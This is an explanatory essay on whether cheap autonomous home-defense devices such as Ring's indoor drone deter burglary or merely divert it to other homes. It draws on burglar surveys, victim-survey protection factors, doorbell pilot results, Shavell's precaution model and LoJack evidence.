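# Would cheap autonomous home defense reduce predation or merely displace it?

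## Autonomous home defense and the claim that it would bring peace

Autonomous home defense is household equipment that detects an intruder and responds without a person directing each step. It may approach the intruder, sound a warning, record, call for help or use force. Burglar alarms have done a little of this for decades, since opening a door breaks a contact and rings a bell even when nobody is home. The newer equipment can also move through a house on its own, and it costs about as much as an ordinary alarm kit.

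Some writers hope that cheap defense will discourage conflict in general. If everyone can protect what they have, they reason, attacking becomes unprofitable and people stop doing it. Economists who study conflict use "predation" to mean taking from others by theft, force or threat, and contrast it with production. For homes, this hope implies that burglary and robbery will decline as protection spreads. The rival prediction is that thieves will rob someone else instead.

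### What a household can buy in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 Ring, the Amazon company best known for its video doorbells, announced a flying indoor camera called the Ring Drone Cam. No customer has one yet. Inquisitr's *Ring unveils $249.99 indoor camera drone and $999.99 patrol robot* (2026) gives a shipping date of 27 January 2027, if the Federal Communications Commission approves the camera.

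Antipov (2026) explains in *Кот в шоке, воры в растерянности* that the owner first carries Ring's drone around the house so that the software can map the rooms and furniture. A triggered Ring camera, sensor or alarm then launches it. It flies to points the owner chose in advance and sends video to the owner's phone. McNeal (2026) adds in *Ring is launching a flying security camera to patrol your home* that it records in 2K resolution in light or darkness. It must return to its dock within eight minutes. A $5 monthly subscription covers video storage and the more advanced features.

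Ring showed an earlier flying camera in 2020, and Consumer Reports listed it at $250 when the company was offering it by invitation, but it never shipped. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, told reporters that the company had struggled to build a practical drone for less than $250 and started again about a year ago with a simpler one. Ring simplified it by moving the navigation onto its servers. According to Antipov, that brought the weight down to 165 grams, since the drone no longer carries the processors and extra sensors. It also means that if the Wi-Fi fails, the drone can only land.

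Fixed equipment is in the same price range. Ring sells outdoor cameras for $149.99 to $219.99, and its *Drone Cam* page lists a five-piece alarm kit at a regular price of $244.95. The Rover Cam, a wheeled robot for businesses, costs $999.99 and has a siren, a loudspeaker and a camera on a telescoping mast.

In another type of product, the remotely guarded system, software detects someone on the property and alerts a guard in a control room, who looks at the video and can talk to the stranger through a loudspeaker or phone the police. Ring announced such a service, Virtual Security Guard, at the same event as the invitation-only drone.

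Sauron, a San Francisco startup that targets rich customers, announced a home system that would identify threats and respond to them immediately (Sauron, 2024). A year later, *Sauron, the high-end home security startup for “super premium” customers* (Loizos, 2025) reported that the product was still in development and would reach the first homes later in 2026 at the earliest. The plan called for about 40 cameras, possibly with lidar, radar and thermal sensors, and former soldiers and police officers on duty around the clock. Loizos reported no price, but that staff would cost a good deal more than $5 a month.

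### Sensing, deciding and acting

The word "autonomous" is used broadly in this market, so it helps to divide a system into three functions. Sensing detects a possible intruder. Deciding determines whether it is a burglar, a teenager coming home late or the cat, and chooses a response. Acting carries out that response.

Door contacts and other cameras do most of the initial sensing for the Drone Cam and trigger its launch. The drone adds a mobile camera. Software plans its route, and the owner cannot steer it by hand. Whoever is holding the phone still decides whether to call the police, so an owner who is asleep or on a plane gets only a recording. Antipov notes that the drone has no microphone, speaker or siren. An intruder sees two small spotlights, hears a loud buzz and knows that a camera is running.

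The Rover Cam has more ways to act, though a person switches on its siren. Sauron planned extensive sensing and left most decisions to its staff. It had not settled how the system would act when Loizos interviewed the chief executive, Maxime Bouvat-Merlin, who was considering loudspeakers and flashing lights. A Washington Post report from the company's launch, excerpted on Slashdot, had described drones that would shine a searchlight on trespassers, but Bouvat-Merlin would say little about them.

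Automation has gone furthest in sensing and moving about. People still do most of the judging, and most devices only produce light, noise and evidence, although a few fire projectiles. False alarms are a practical reason to keep a person involved. Bouvat-Merlin complained that existing systems produce so many that police assume the next one is false too and stay away. Live video of a stranger in the kitchen might get a better response than a bare alarm signal, or it might only let the owner watch the burglary.

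Since the Drone Cam has not shipped, nobody has measured its effect on crime. The existing evidence concerns locks, alarms, fixed cameras, vehicle trackers and guns, and the three functions give a rough test of how far that evidence applies to the drone. A burglar responds to what the equipment does to him and what he believes it will do. To him, a drone that lights up and films a room is close to a fixed camera with a floodlight, so findings about such cameras give a fair first guess at the drone's effect. Guns are a poor comparison because nothing Ring sells can hurt him.

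### Two steps, and the gap between them

The hopeful argument has two steps. Protection makes each home that has it unprofitable to attack. And once enough homes have it, predation ends.

The claim about the single home is a piece of arithmetic. Let *p* be the offender's chance of getting away with the goods, *V* what the goods are worth to him, *q* his chance of arrest, *L* what an arrest would cost him, and *c* the effort and nerves the job takes. Let *w* be the value of the best other thing he could do with the evening. The attack pays when

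*pV − qL − c > w*

Target hardening means making a particular target more difficult, slower or riskier to attack. It works by lowering *p* or raising *q* and *c*. In an invented example, a thief considering an ordinary house has a 90% chance of getting away with goods worth $500 to him and a 5% risk of an arrest that would cost him $3,000, and he counts the effort as a $50 loss. His expected gain is $450 − $150 − $50, or $250, so he goes in if his alternative is worth $100. If a drone cuts his chance of success to 60% and triples his risk of arrest, he expects to lose $200 and leaves the house alone.

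Even this step has a limit, because *V* varies enormously. Loizos recounts a November 2025 robbery at the San Francisco home of two tech investors, in which robbers took $11 million in cryptocurrency during 90 minutes of torture and threats. A one-in-a-thousand chance at that sum is worth $11,000, or 22 times the haul from the ordinary house. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. Even if it favors the defender when the haul is $500, it may not protect someone who owns a fortune.

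Even if the first step is entirely correct, the second does not follow, because an offender deterred from one house has other options besides going without crime that evening. He can target any other house within reach, such as the one next door, which would still net him $250, or commit any other crime he knows how to commit.

He will give up burglary only if every target within reach is worth less than $100 to him, or if finding an unprotected one costs him more than the $150 difference. *w* may also come from another crime, such as shoplifting, in which case a city could protect every home and end burglary without ending predation.

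Ring's product page has a picture of the drone in a living room while a person in a dark hoodie leaves through open patio doors. For the buyer that is a complete success, wherever the person goes next. Bouvat-Merlin, describing how early warnings should work, said they would convince people that "this is the wrong house to rob and the wrong decision to make." The first conclusion leads to diversion, where an offender chooses a different target because this one is visibly protected, and the second leads to deterrence, where the total number of attempts falls because offending is less rewarding. The homeowner avoids a burglary either way, so the market does not particularly favor deterrence.

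Whether home defense reduces burglary or displaces it depends on what happens at unprotected homes. In a hypothetical group of 100 similar homes with 12 burglaries a year, 60 install protection that stops burglary there entirely. Those 60 would otherwise have had 7.2 of the 12 burglaries. If burglars commit those 7.2 at the other 40 homes instead, the total stays at 12 and the yearly risk at an unprotected home rises from 12% to 30%. The diversion share, meaning the extra crimes at unprotected targets divided by the crimes avoided at protected ones, is then 7.2 divided by 7.2, or 1, which means that every burglary avoided at a protected home happened at an unprotected one.

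Suppose instead that some burglars quit because burglary has become less rewarding, and the total drops to 8. The unprotected homes now suffer 3.2 more burglaries than before, and the diversion share is 3.2 divided by 7.2, or about 0.44. The protection has reduced burglary overall but left 40 households worse off.

The share can also be negative. If burglars become wary of the whole street, they target its unprotected homes less too. Criminologists use the term "diffusion of benefits" for a fall in crime among places or people that the prevention measure did not cover.

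Much depends on whether an offender can recognize the protection before choosing a target. Visible protection makes it easy for him to choose another house, while hidden protection leaves him in some doubt about all of them. An indoor drone on its dock can't be seen from the street, but Siminoff sold it partly on its visibility. He said that when a doorbell's motion detector goes off at night, a prowler would notice "spotlights and something flying across the window." That may well protect the house with the drone, but it also shows the prowler which house to avoid.

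### Five ways for crime to move

Diversion to another house is only one way for crime to move. Displacement is the wider term for any shift of crime caused by prevention, and it comes in five kinds:

- Place: cameras and drones spread through one suburb, and the burglar drives to the next one.
- Time: a family runs its patrols at night and switches them off at breakfast, so the burglar comes in the morning.
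- Target: he stays on the street but picks the house without a camera, or takes the bicycle from the garden, where an indoor drone cannot follow.
- Method: he gives up searching bedrooms at leisure, smashes a window, grabs the laptop on the table and is gone before the drone reaches the room.
- Offense: he gives up on houses and robs people in the street, or learns to cheat them over the phone.

A study that counts burglaries on neighboring streets can detect a shift of place or target, but it will usually miss a burglar who has switched to fraud. The kinds of displacement also differ in harm. A household may lose less in a smash-and-grab than in a thorough search, while a street robbery physically endangers someone who might otherwise have been burgled while out. The diversion share is a count of crimes, so it gives all of these equal weight.

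### How much burglary there is to prevent

The 12% risk in the imaginary street makes the arithmetic easy but is far too high. The FBI estimated about 780,000 burglaries in the United States in 2024, or about 229 for every 100,000 people. That figure includes shops and offices, but even if all the burglaries had been in homes, the rate would be about six for every 1,000 households. In England and Wales, the police recorded roughly a quarter of a million burglaries in the year to March 2025, or around 400 for every 100,000 people. That would be ten for every 1,000 households if all of them had been in homes. The two places define burglary differently, so the difference between their rates means little. Household surveys give higher rates than police records because many victims never report the burglary.

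Rates this low make home defense hard to study. On average, 200 American homes would have about one recorded burglary a year, so a trial of that size could not distinguish an excellent device from a useless one.

A drone with a low price per home can still be expensive per burglary prevented. Five years of the Drone Cam, including its subscription, costs about $550 per home, or $550,000 for 1,000 homes. At six burglaries a year, those 1,000 homes would otherwise have 30 burglaries over the five years. If the drone halved that number, which is an assumption and perhaps a generous one, the homes would avoid 15 burglaries, at nearly $37,000 each. If one third of those 15 were diverted to other homes, only 10 would be prevented, at $55,000 each.

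## How protection stops a break-in at the home that has it

A burglar has to choose a house, make sure nobody is home, get in, find something worth taking and leave with it. Most household devices work at only one or two of these steps. Locks restrict access, while lights make a house look occupied and a stranger easier to see, as Thompson, Tseloni and Tilley explain in *Which security devices reduce burglary?* (2018). An indoor drone mostly works at the later steps. If a door contact launches it, the burglar has already chosen the house and opened the door.

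| Step | Older devices that can interrupt it | What Ring's indoor drone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a house | Outdoor lights, visible cameras, alarm signs | Nothing, unless a sign advertises it |
| Checking for people | Lights on a timer, a doorbell the owner answers by phone | Fly past a window with its lights on, if an outdoor camera launches it |
| Getting in | Door and window locks, bars | Nothing |
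| Searching | Siren | Arrive in the room, light it and send live video |
| Getting away | Recordings | Supply closer footage |

### What burglars say

Blevins, Kuhns and Lee (2012), in *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*, surveyed 422 people in prison for burglary in Kentucky, North Carolina and Ohio. Only 12% usually planned their burglaries, while about 41% usually acted on the spur of the moment and 37% said it varied. Those who did plan often completed the burglary within a day. Sanders, Blevins and Kuhns (2016), in *Exploring and Understanding Differences Between Deliberate and Impulsive Male and Female Burglars*, counted 257 impulsive burglars and 119 deliberate ones.

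About 83% of the burglars said they would try to find out whether a place had an alarm, and 60% said an alarm would make them look for another target. This is diversion, the subject of Collett-Schmitt's *Alarming Behavior*. Of those who discovered an alarm after they had started, half said they never carried on, 37% sometimes did and 13% always did. Just over half of the sample considered signs of an alarm an effective deterrent, half said the same of outdoor cameras, and only 16% said so of outdoor lighting.

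An alarm-industry foundation funded this survey, according to UNC Charlotte's *Through the eyes of a burglar*, and only 28% of the invited prisoners took part. But their answers resemble what burglars still at large told Wright and Decker for a 1994 study. According to Blevins and colleagues' summary of that study, most burglars were wary of alarms and dogs, and their greatest concern was finding somebody at home. They also disliked deadbolts but could get past them with tools or force.

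Other burglars took security less seriously. The 50 whom Nee and Meenaghan interviewed for a 2006 study mentioned it less often than signs of wealth, cover or an easy getaway. *The effectiveness of burglary security devices* (Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 50 felt security features rarely stopped them because householders were so careless about locking up. A drone that launches itself would get around some of that carelessness, although owners may well switch it off if it keeps responding to false alarms.

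### Burglary in virtual reality

A burglar may boast or forget in an interview, and he may not know why he passed one house and entered the next. Psychologists have therefore built virtual houses and watched people burgle them. In an early test of this method, six former burglars and six students each searched a real house and a simulated copy of it, and they behaved much the same way in both, according to *Virtual Burglary* by van Gelder, Nee and colleagues.

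Nee, Meenaghan and others (2019) ran a mock burglary with 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 people who were not offenders. The burglars scouted the neighborhood more thoroughly and efficiently than the other two groups. Inside the house, they spent more time in the areas with valuables and covered less ground. A burglar who searches this way may finish before help arrives.

Van Gelder and his team recruited 77 male students for the *Virtual Burglary* experiment. Each received €5 for taking part and could earn up to €5 more from what he stole, unless the program caught him first. The researchers told some students that the chance of being caught was high and others that it was low. Separately, they sounded an alarm for some students three minutes after they entered.

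Students told that their chance of capture (*q* in the burglar's arithmetic) was high left after 274 seconds on average, compared with 314 for the others, and took goods worth 23% less. The alarm had no significant effect on how long they stayed or what they took. But these were students, there were fewer than 20 in each combination of conditions, and they had not been told that the siren would bring anyone. A real burglar may expect an alarm to bring someone, or he may know that police often ignore alarms.

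The experiment closest to testing a robot that approaches and speaks used a virtual human neighbor. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020), 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 students searched a virtual neighborhood for a target. Some of them came across a man talking on the phone in his front yard. Depending on the condition, he ignored them, watched them, or walked toward them and asked whether he could help. A control group did not meet him.

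Burglars who met the man rated their risk of getting caught at 3.32 on a five-point scale, against 2.82 in the control group, and found the neighborhood less attractive. Whether he ignored them, watched them or spoke made no significant difference, so if a drone has a similar effect, Ring may have lost little by leaving out the loudspeaker. However, the burglars' stated willingness to commit a burglary there and then, measured by a questionnaire in prison, was no lower with the man present (2.81) than without him (2.77). The word "deters" in the paper's title is too strong for that result.

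### What the victim surveys show

Tseloni and colleagues pooled data from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large household survey, for 2008/09 to 2011/12. They compared the security equipment in 37,416 households with that in 2,245 homes that a burglar had entered and 1,356 where one had tried and failed.

Homes without any security device made up 4.9% of all homes but 36.6% of burgled ones, a ratio of about 7.5. For homes with only window locks and double locks or deadlocks on the doors, the ratio was 0.59. Dividing 7.5 by 0.59 gives a "security protection factor" of about 12.5. A factor of 1 means that homes with the devices were burgled at the same rate as homes with none, and a factor below 1 means that they were burgled at a higher rate.

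| Devices in the home | Factor for burglary with entry | Factor for attempted burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Door locks only | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| External lights only | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Window and door locks | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Window and door locks, external lights | 34 | 14 |
| The same plus an alarm | 16 | 7.6 |
| Window and door locks, external and indoor lights | 49 | 22 |
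| The same plus an alarm | 30 | 11 |

Combinations of devices protected homes far better than single devices. Locks and lights together gave more protection than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because burglars dislike having to work longer on a door under a light. But homes with three well-chosen devices had about the same average protection as homes with four or five.

Nottingham Trent University later promoted the combination with a factor of 49 as WIDE, which stands for window locks, indoor lights, door locks and external lights, as Breese reported in *Research reveals best burglary deterrents, and identifies those most at risk* (2019). The factor is a rough estimate, since only 14 of the burgled homes in the 2008–2012 data had exactly that set. A set of six devices had an even higher factor, 139, but that figure is based on three burgled homes, and Tseloni and colleagues treat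 it as an outlier.

The alarm results are harder to dismiss, because 106 of the burgled homes had an alarm and no other protection. They also conflict with the views of the imprisoned American burglars, who rated alarms far above lights. In the English and Welsh data, lights appeared to reduce the risk of burglary, while alarms appeared to increase it.

Tseloni and colleagues offer several explanations. An alarm on an otherwise unprotected house may suggest to burglars that there are valuables inside, or its owner may forget to set it and become careless about the windows. Some respondents may have mistaken false alarms for attempted burglaries. Some households may have bought the alarm because they had already been burgled. Tseloni warned in a Loughborough University statement that it would be premature to stop encouraging people to install alarms.

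### Who buys security, and when

The last of those explanations is selection bias. Households do not acquire alarms at random, so comparing homes with and without alarms also compares different kinds of households. Tseloni and colleagues cite a 1999 analysis of the same national survey, which found that victims' use of alarms and external lights doubled after a first burglary. Past victims are also more likely than other people to be burgled.

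An effective alarm can appear to increase burglary if its buyers already faced a higher risk. Suppose ordinary homes have a 1% yearly risk of burglary, while homes that have already been burgled have a 4% risk. If only the previous victims buy alarms, and the alarms halve their risk, it will still be 2%. A researcher who compares the two groups will find twice the burglary rate at homes with alarms, even though the alarms prevented half of the burglaries there.

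Tseloni and colleagues partly guarded against this by recording what victims had at the time of the burglary, so a lock bought the following week doesn't count as a failure. But an alarm bought after a burglary five years earlier still counts as a failure if the home is burgled again.

Selection can also make a device look more effective than it is. Poorer households can afford less equipment, and tenants may need a landlord's permission to install it. If homes with no security are also more common in districts with more burglary, some of the 12.5 or the 49 is due to the district rather than the devices. People who install four devices are probably also more careful about locking their doors, which would add to the devices' apparent effect.

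Income doesn't seem to fully explain why protected homes are burgled less. An earlier study by Tilley, Tseloni and Farrell compared households with incomes below £5,000. Those with window locks, door locks and at least one other device had 25 times lower odds of burglary than those with no devices. Yet in 1997, window and door locks alone gave effectively no protection to households with incomes of £20,000 to £29,999. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) used surveys from 1992 to 2011/12 and concluded that better security helped cause the fall in burglary. The cleanest test is one in which owners don't choose their own security, as happened under a Dutch rule on security in new houses.

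The best-known American alarm study, Lee's (2008) *The Impact of Home Burglar Alarm Systems on Residential Burglaries*, has the same problem. It combined police records, alarm permits and census data for 90 census tracts in Newark, New Jersey. Burglaries there fell steadily from 2001 to 2005 while the number of registered alarms rose, and Lee credited the alarms, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Study Links Burglary Reduction to Increase in Alarms Systems*. Lee and Wilson (2013) published the work in an academic journal as *Spatial Impact of Burglar Alarms on the Decline of Residential Burglary*.

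The foundation that later paid for the prison survey also funded the Newark study. The trade report said the researchers had ruled out other factors, but Lee's own list of limitations includes the lack of a "multiple factor approach," unregistered alarms, and a sudden increase in permits, which might partly reflect owners registering alarms they already had. A single city where alarms increased while burglary fell is weak evidence that the alarms caused the drop.

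### Video doorbells

Doorbell cameras are the widely sold products most similar to the drone. They detect a visitor automatically, record him and let the owner talk to him from anywhere. In Ring's *Keeping More Neighborhoods Safe*, Siminoff claimed that break-ins in a Los Angeles neighborhood fell by 55% after 10% of homes had the doorbells. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD, 2016), Ring's partner in the 2015 pilot, announced that no resident with a device had been burgled.

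The pilot was small. MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) reported around 40 doorbells in the neighborhood, Wilshire Park. (ABC7's *LAPD pilot program uses smartphone app to reduce burglaries* gave a figure of 500, but that was Ring's total donation to Wilshire Park and another community.) If 40 doorbells covered 10% of homes, the neighborhood had about 400. Even at five times the national burglary rate, the 40 homes would be expected to have less than one burglary between them in six months, so the absence of any is not evidence that the doorbells worked. At that rate, all 400 homes would be expected to have about six, and a 55% fall would mean three or four fewer burglaries.

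If the 40 homes with doorbells faced average risk, ending burglary at all of them would reduce the neighborhood's total by 10%. The other 45 percentage points of the 55% drop would have to come from homes without a doorbell. Siminoff did say that the device protects the houses around it, but that is a much bigger claim than saying it protects its owner.

Later counts were less favorable to Ring. The LAPD found a 21% decline over a ten-month period, which it adjusted to 42% because burglary had risen in the surrounding area. MIT Technology Review checked public data for the three police districts containing the doorbells and found that burglaries there had increased during both periods. The districts do not match the pilot area exactly, so this does not refute Ring's figure, but Ring would not share the data behind it. In 2017 Wilshire Park had more burglaries than in any of the previous seven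 years. The homeowners' association in nearby Country Club Park said Ring had run a parallel test there with 200 devices. Ring never published a result, and burglaries there rose three years in a row.

West Valley City, Utah, ran its own comparison from September 2017 to August 2018. The city distributed doorbells to about 10% of the households in an area of 764 homes and used a neighboring area of 754 homes as a control. Burglaries fell by 41% in the area that received doorbells and by 50% in the control area. At the national rate, 764 homes have about five burglaries a year, so a single burglary could reverse the result, and it is not evidence that doorbells attract burglars. Ring had also offered discounts in both areas.

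In Newark, Ring donated more than 500 doorbells and cameras in 2018 and reported that burglaries in the two pilot neighborhoods fell by more than half from April through July. Burglaries fell by as much as 65% in some other parts of the city.

Newer research has not settled the question. Undark's *Do Video Doorbells Really Help to Deter Crime?* (2023) describes a study by Dan Calacci and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab of posts on Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing footage and warnings. In Los Angeles in 2019, they found no significant correlation between how often people posted and the local rates of burglary, theft and similar crimes. This finding is only loosely relevant, because the number of posts is a poor measure of the number of doorbells, and fearful districts may buy more doorbells. The criminologist Ben Stickle told Undark that the preventive effect had "really not been studied,"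 and no controlled trial seems to have tested it since.

### What an autonomous responder adds

An indoor drone's clearest advantage is speed. Most burglaries in the prison survey lasted less than ten minutes, so a drone that reaches the room in seconds could interrupt a search that would be over before the police arrived. However, half of the burglars who found an alarm after starting said they never carried on. If that is true, a siren is enough to stop them, and the drone's extra value depends on how it affects the other half. Some of those were confident enough to continue with a siren going off, and it's hard to say how they would react to a 165-gram drone.

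The drone also gives the home a sort of presence, but nobody knows whether burglars, who fear meeting people, would fear a drone in the same way. It might suggest that someone is watching, but it might equally suggest that the owners are out, since a person at home could simply turn on the light. A review of 40 years of research on closed-circuit television, mentioned in Undark, associated actively monitored cameras with a significant reduction in crime but found no such reduction for passively monitored ones. A drone resembles an actively monitored camera while its owner is awake and looking at the phone, but is closer to a passively monitored one while the owner is asleep.

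Recording a break-in may also deter burglars by raising the chance of arrest. Wheeler estimated in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published* that public cameras raised the chance of police clearing a case from about 10% to 12%, with most of the gain in thefts. For a burglar who would lose $3,000 from an arrest, two extra percentage points add $60 to the expected loss. That would not have stopped the thief who stood to gain $150 more from an ordinary house than from his next best option. Close-range indoor footage of a face may help more than street footage, but someone still has to identify the face. Akron, Ohio, gave away nearly all of 460 Ring doorbells in 2023, and late that year its police could not name a case in which the program had directly helped.

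Researchers could test some of this before the drone reaches many homes. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Virtual Burglary Project* already varies lighting, alarms, signs and bystanders in its simulated neighborhoods, and adding a virtual drone would be a small change. Researchers could then test whether burglars leave sooner when the drone appears, and whether they still do once they have learned that it can't touch them.

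A field trial would have to assign drones by lottery, so that worried or previously burgled households did not end up with most of them. At the national burglary rate, a one-year trial would need about 7,800 homes with drones and as many without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of burglaries. In a district with five times as much burglary, about 1,500 homes in each group would be enough, roughly three times the number of devices Ring gave away in Newark.

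## When thieves go to another house instead

Assigning drones by lottery would keep worried households from getting most of them, but burglars could still move from homes with drones to homes without. If both kinds of home are on the same streets, a burglar who turns away from a drone may break in across the road. The trial would then record an extra burglary at a home without a drone, and so overstate how much drones reduce burglary.

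In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar homes, there are 20 burglaries a year. The owners of half the homes install a visible device, and burglaries at those homes fall from 10 to 4. Two of the six avoided burglaries move to the other half, which now has 12. Anyone who compares the two halves will find 67% fewer burglaries at the protected homes, since 4 is a third of 12, but the total has fallen by only 20%, from 20 to 16.

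The table adds three other outcomes. The device does exactly the same for its owners in every row.

| What burglars do | Burglaries at protected homes | Burglaries at other homes | How much safer protected homes look | Fall in the total | Diversion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all six burglaries | 4 | 16 | 75% | 0% | 1 |
| Move two | 4 | 12 | 67% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Move none | 4 | 10 | 60% | 30% | 0 |
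| Avoid the other homes a little too | 4 | 8 | 50% | 40% | −0.33 |

Comparing protected homes with unprotected ones makes a device look more effective the more burglary it pushes onto the unprotected homes. A device that burglars can't see looks least effective. If half the homes have one, and burglaries fall from 10 to 7 in each half because burglars can't tell which homes are protected, the protected homes look no safer than the others, even though total burglary has fallen by 30%.

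The protection factors from the Crime Survey for England and Wales come from this sort of comparison, so they include an unknown amount of diversion. Before-and-after figures can mislead in the same way. In the example, burglaries fell by six at protected homes and rose by two at the others. A researcher who used the others as a control group would credit the device with preventing eight burglaries. To measure diversion, researchers also need some homes that burglars would not switch to, perhaps because those homes are too far away.

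### Shavell's model

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, worked out how much protection households would buy if each considered only its own interests. His model has no police, and all households are identical. Each spends *x* on precautions. A thief who gets in takes goods worth *s(x)*, which shrinks as *x* rises. The household wants to minimize its expected loss plus its spending:

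*p(x)s(x) + x*

Here *p* is the chance that a thief enters the home. (In the burglar's calculation, *p* was his chance of getting away with the goods.) Each thief keeps entering homes until the effort of entering one more equals the value of what he would take. If every home becomes harder to steal from, thieves stop sooner and *p* falls for every home.

Precautions can help in three ways. They can reduce what a thief takes once he is inside, as a safe does. They can divert him to another house, if he can see them before he breaks in. And if many households take them, they can reduce theft overall by making it less rewarding. A single household ignores this last effect when it decides what to buy, because one home among thousands has almost no influence on how much thieves steal.

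Shavell's conditions for the best level of spending show what each buyer takes into account:

| Who decides | What the last dollar must pay for itself through | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One household, hidden protection | Smaller losses | −*ps′* = 1 |
| One household, visible protection | Smaller losses and diversion | −*ps′* − *p₁s* = 1 |
| All households together | Smaller losses and deterrence | −*ps′* − *p′s* = 1 |

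In these formulas, *s′* is the change in the loss when a household spends a little more, *p₁* is the change in one home's risk when it alone spends more, and *p′* is the change in each home's risk when they all do. All three are negative, which is why the formulas have minus signs.

A household buying hidden protection ignores the benefit of deterring thieves, so it always buys less than households would choose together. A household buying visible protection also ignores that benefit, but it counts the benefit of diverting thieves to other houses. The benefit it counts may be larger or smaller than the one it ignores, so households may buy too much or too little.

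As a made-up example, suppose the yearly risk of burglary is 1% and a burglar takes $4,000, so each household expects to lose $40 a year. A hidden safe costs $25 a year and halves the haul. A household that buys one alone saves 1% of $2,000, or $20 a year, which is less than the safe costs. If everyone bought a safe and burglars responded by committing half as many burglaries, each household would expect to lose only $10 a year. Adding the cost of the safe brings the total to $35, so every household would be $5 better off, but nobody buys a safe because a household acting alone would lose $5.

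Suppose a visible camera costs $25 a year and doesn't reduce how much a burglar takes, but cuts the first buyer's risk of burglary from 1% to 0.2% because burglars go next door. The buyer's expected loss falls by $32, so the camera is worth buying, and the neighbors soon buy cameras too. Once everyone has one, burglars have no easier house to go to, and the risk settles at, say, 0.8%. Each household now pays $25 for the camera and expects to lose $32 to burglary, a total of $57 instead of the original $40. A household that took its camera down would do even worse, because the only house without one would attract burglars from the whole area.

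van Ypersele and Hotte (2005), in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, came to a harsher conclusion about visible protection. In their model it always harms other people, while hidden protection deters crime in general. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as visible. Shavell's thieves see precautions with some error, and if the error is large enough, diversion almost disappears and a "visible" device works much like a hidden one.

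Whether people buy too little hidden protection also depends on whose costs count. Shavell treats theft as a transfer from one person to another, so the social cost is what households spend on precautions plus the effort thieves put into stealing. By that standard, a smaller haul is no gain to society, and households may buy either too much or too little hidden protection. Shavell accepts that some readers will want to count the stolen property and ignore the thieves' costs. The right measure is then what victims lose plus what they spend on precautions. That seems more sensible for burglary, especially since a burglar may get much less for a stolen laptop than it was worth to its owner.

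### Spending more than the neighbors

Shavell explains in a footnote why he lets thieves make mistakes about precautions. If thieves could see precautions perfectly, a household that spent one dollar more than all the others would never be burgled. Every household would then want to outspend the others, and spending would rise until no home was worth entering. The only possible equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no household wants to change its spending, would have no theft.

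An equilibrium in which every home spends enough to make burglary unprofitable may not exist. Suppose that takes $5,000 a year per home, while an unprotected home would lose $4,000 a year even if it were burgled every year. A household would then save $1,000 by dropping its protection. Others would do the same, burglary would pay again, and each household would again gain by spending a little more than its neighbors, so there is no level of spending that no household would want to change.

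Real burglars don't judge a home's security this accurately, but the race between households doesn't require them to. Koo and Png showed in a 1994 model that when one potential victim adds visible security, others spend more too. They also found that security is more likely to divert crime than to deter it when the property is valuable or when criminals can easily find other victims, as burglars can on a suburban street.

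Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele, in *Crime, wealth, and protection*, added the thief's choice of how carefully to look. In their model, a thief comes across one house at random, can make an effort to find a second, and robs whichever is more profitable. Thieves gain more from comparing houses when protection varies more, and households gain more from being better protected than their neighbors when thieves compare more. As a result, even identical households spend different amounts on protection. The model assumes a fixed number of thieves who each commit one crime, so it can explain which houses they rob but not whether protection makes any of them stop.

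Some evidence suggests that people respond to what their neighbors buy. This is hard to measure because a burglary scare may lead a whole street to buy protection at once. Amodio (2013), in *Crime Protection Investment Spillovers*, got around this in Buenos Aires by looking at people whose friends or relatives had been victims of crime elsewhere in the city. Those people bought more protection for reasons unrelated to their own street, so Amodio could see whether their neighbors followed.

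Residents copied their neighbors' cameras and alarms, but not their special door locks, window bars or outdoor lights. Amodio took this to mean that the number of criminals does not fall much as protection spreads, or that residents believe it doesn't. But bars and lights are at least as easy to see from the street as an alarm, so residents who were only trying to avoid being the easiest target should have copied those too. They may just have heard about the cameras from their neighbors, and an indoor drone could spread the same way because people would talk about it.

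### Hidden trackers in American cities

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Cars with LoJack have no sticker, so thieves cannot tell which cars have it, and buying it does not make the owner's car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in thefts therefore benefits car owners in general. Ayres and Levitt (1998) tried to measure that benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*.

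LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and South Florida in 1988, and was in 12 markets by the end of 1994, so Ayres and Levitt could compare places that had it with places that didn't yet. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study, describes data on 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, including their economic conditions, police and age distribution. LoJack went mainly into new cars, so even after five years in a market only about 2% of cars had one.

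Car theft fell sharply in the central cities and more modestly in the rest of each state. Other crimes hardly changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary or robbery in large numbers. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the research organization that first circulated the study, estimates that every three LoJacks in central cities prevented one theft a year. It also reports that car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach since LoJack arrived. These before-and-after changes include the effects of whatever else was happening in those cities.

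Preventing one theft for every three devices is a very large effect. The slides give an average of 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents in the LoJack cities. If there is one car for every two residents, three cars would have about 0.11 thefts a year between them. Three LoJacks would therefore prevent about nine times as many thefts as the three cars would otherwise have had.

That is possible only if the trackers affect people who steal many cars. If 3% of cars have a LoJack, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, and a thief who steals 100 has a 95% chance. One may be enough, because the signal leads the police to wherever he keeps the cars. According to NBER, the arrest rate was three times as high for thefts of cars with LoJack as for thefts of cars without it, and in Los Angeles the trackers led to the breakup of 53 "chop shops," where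 thieves take cars apart to sell the parts.

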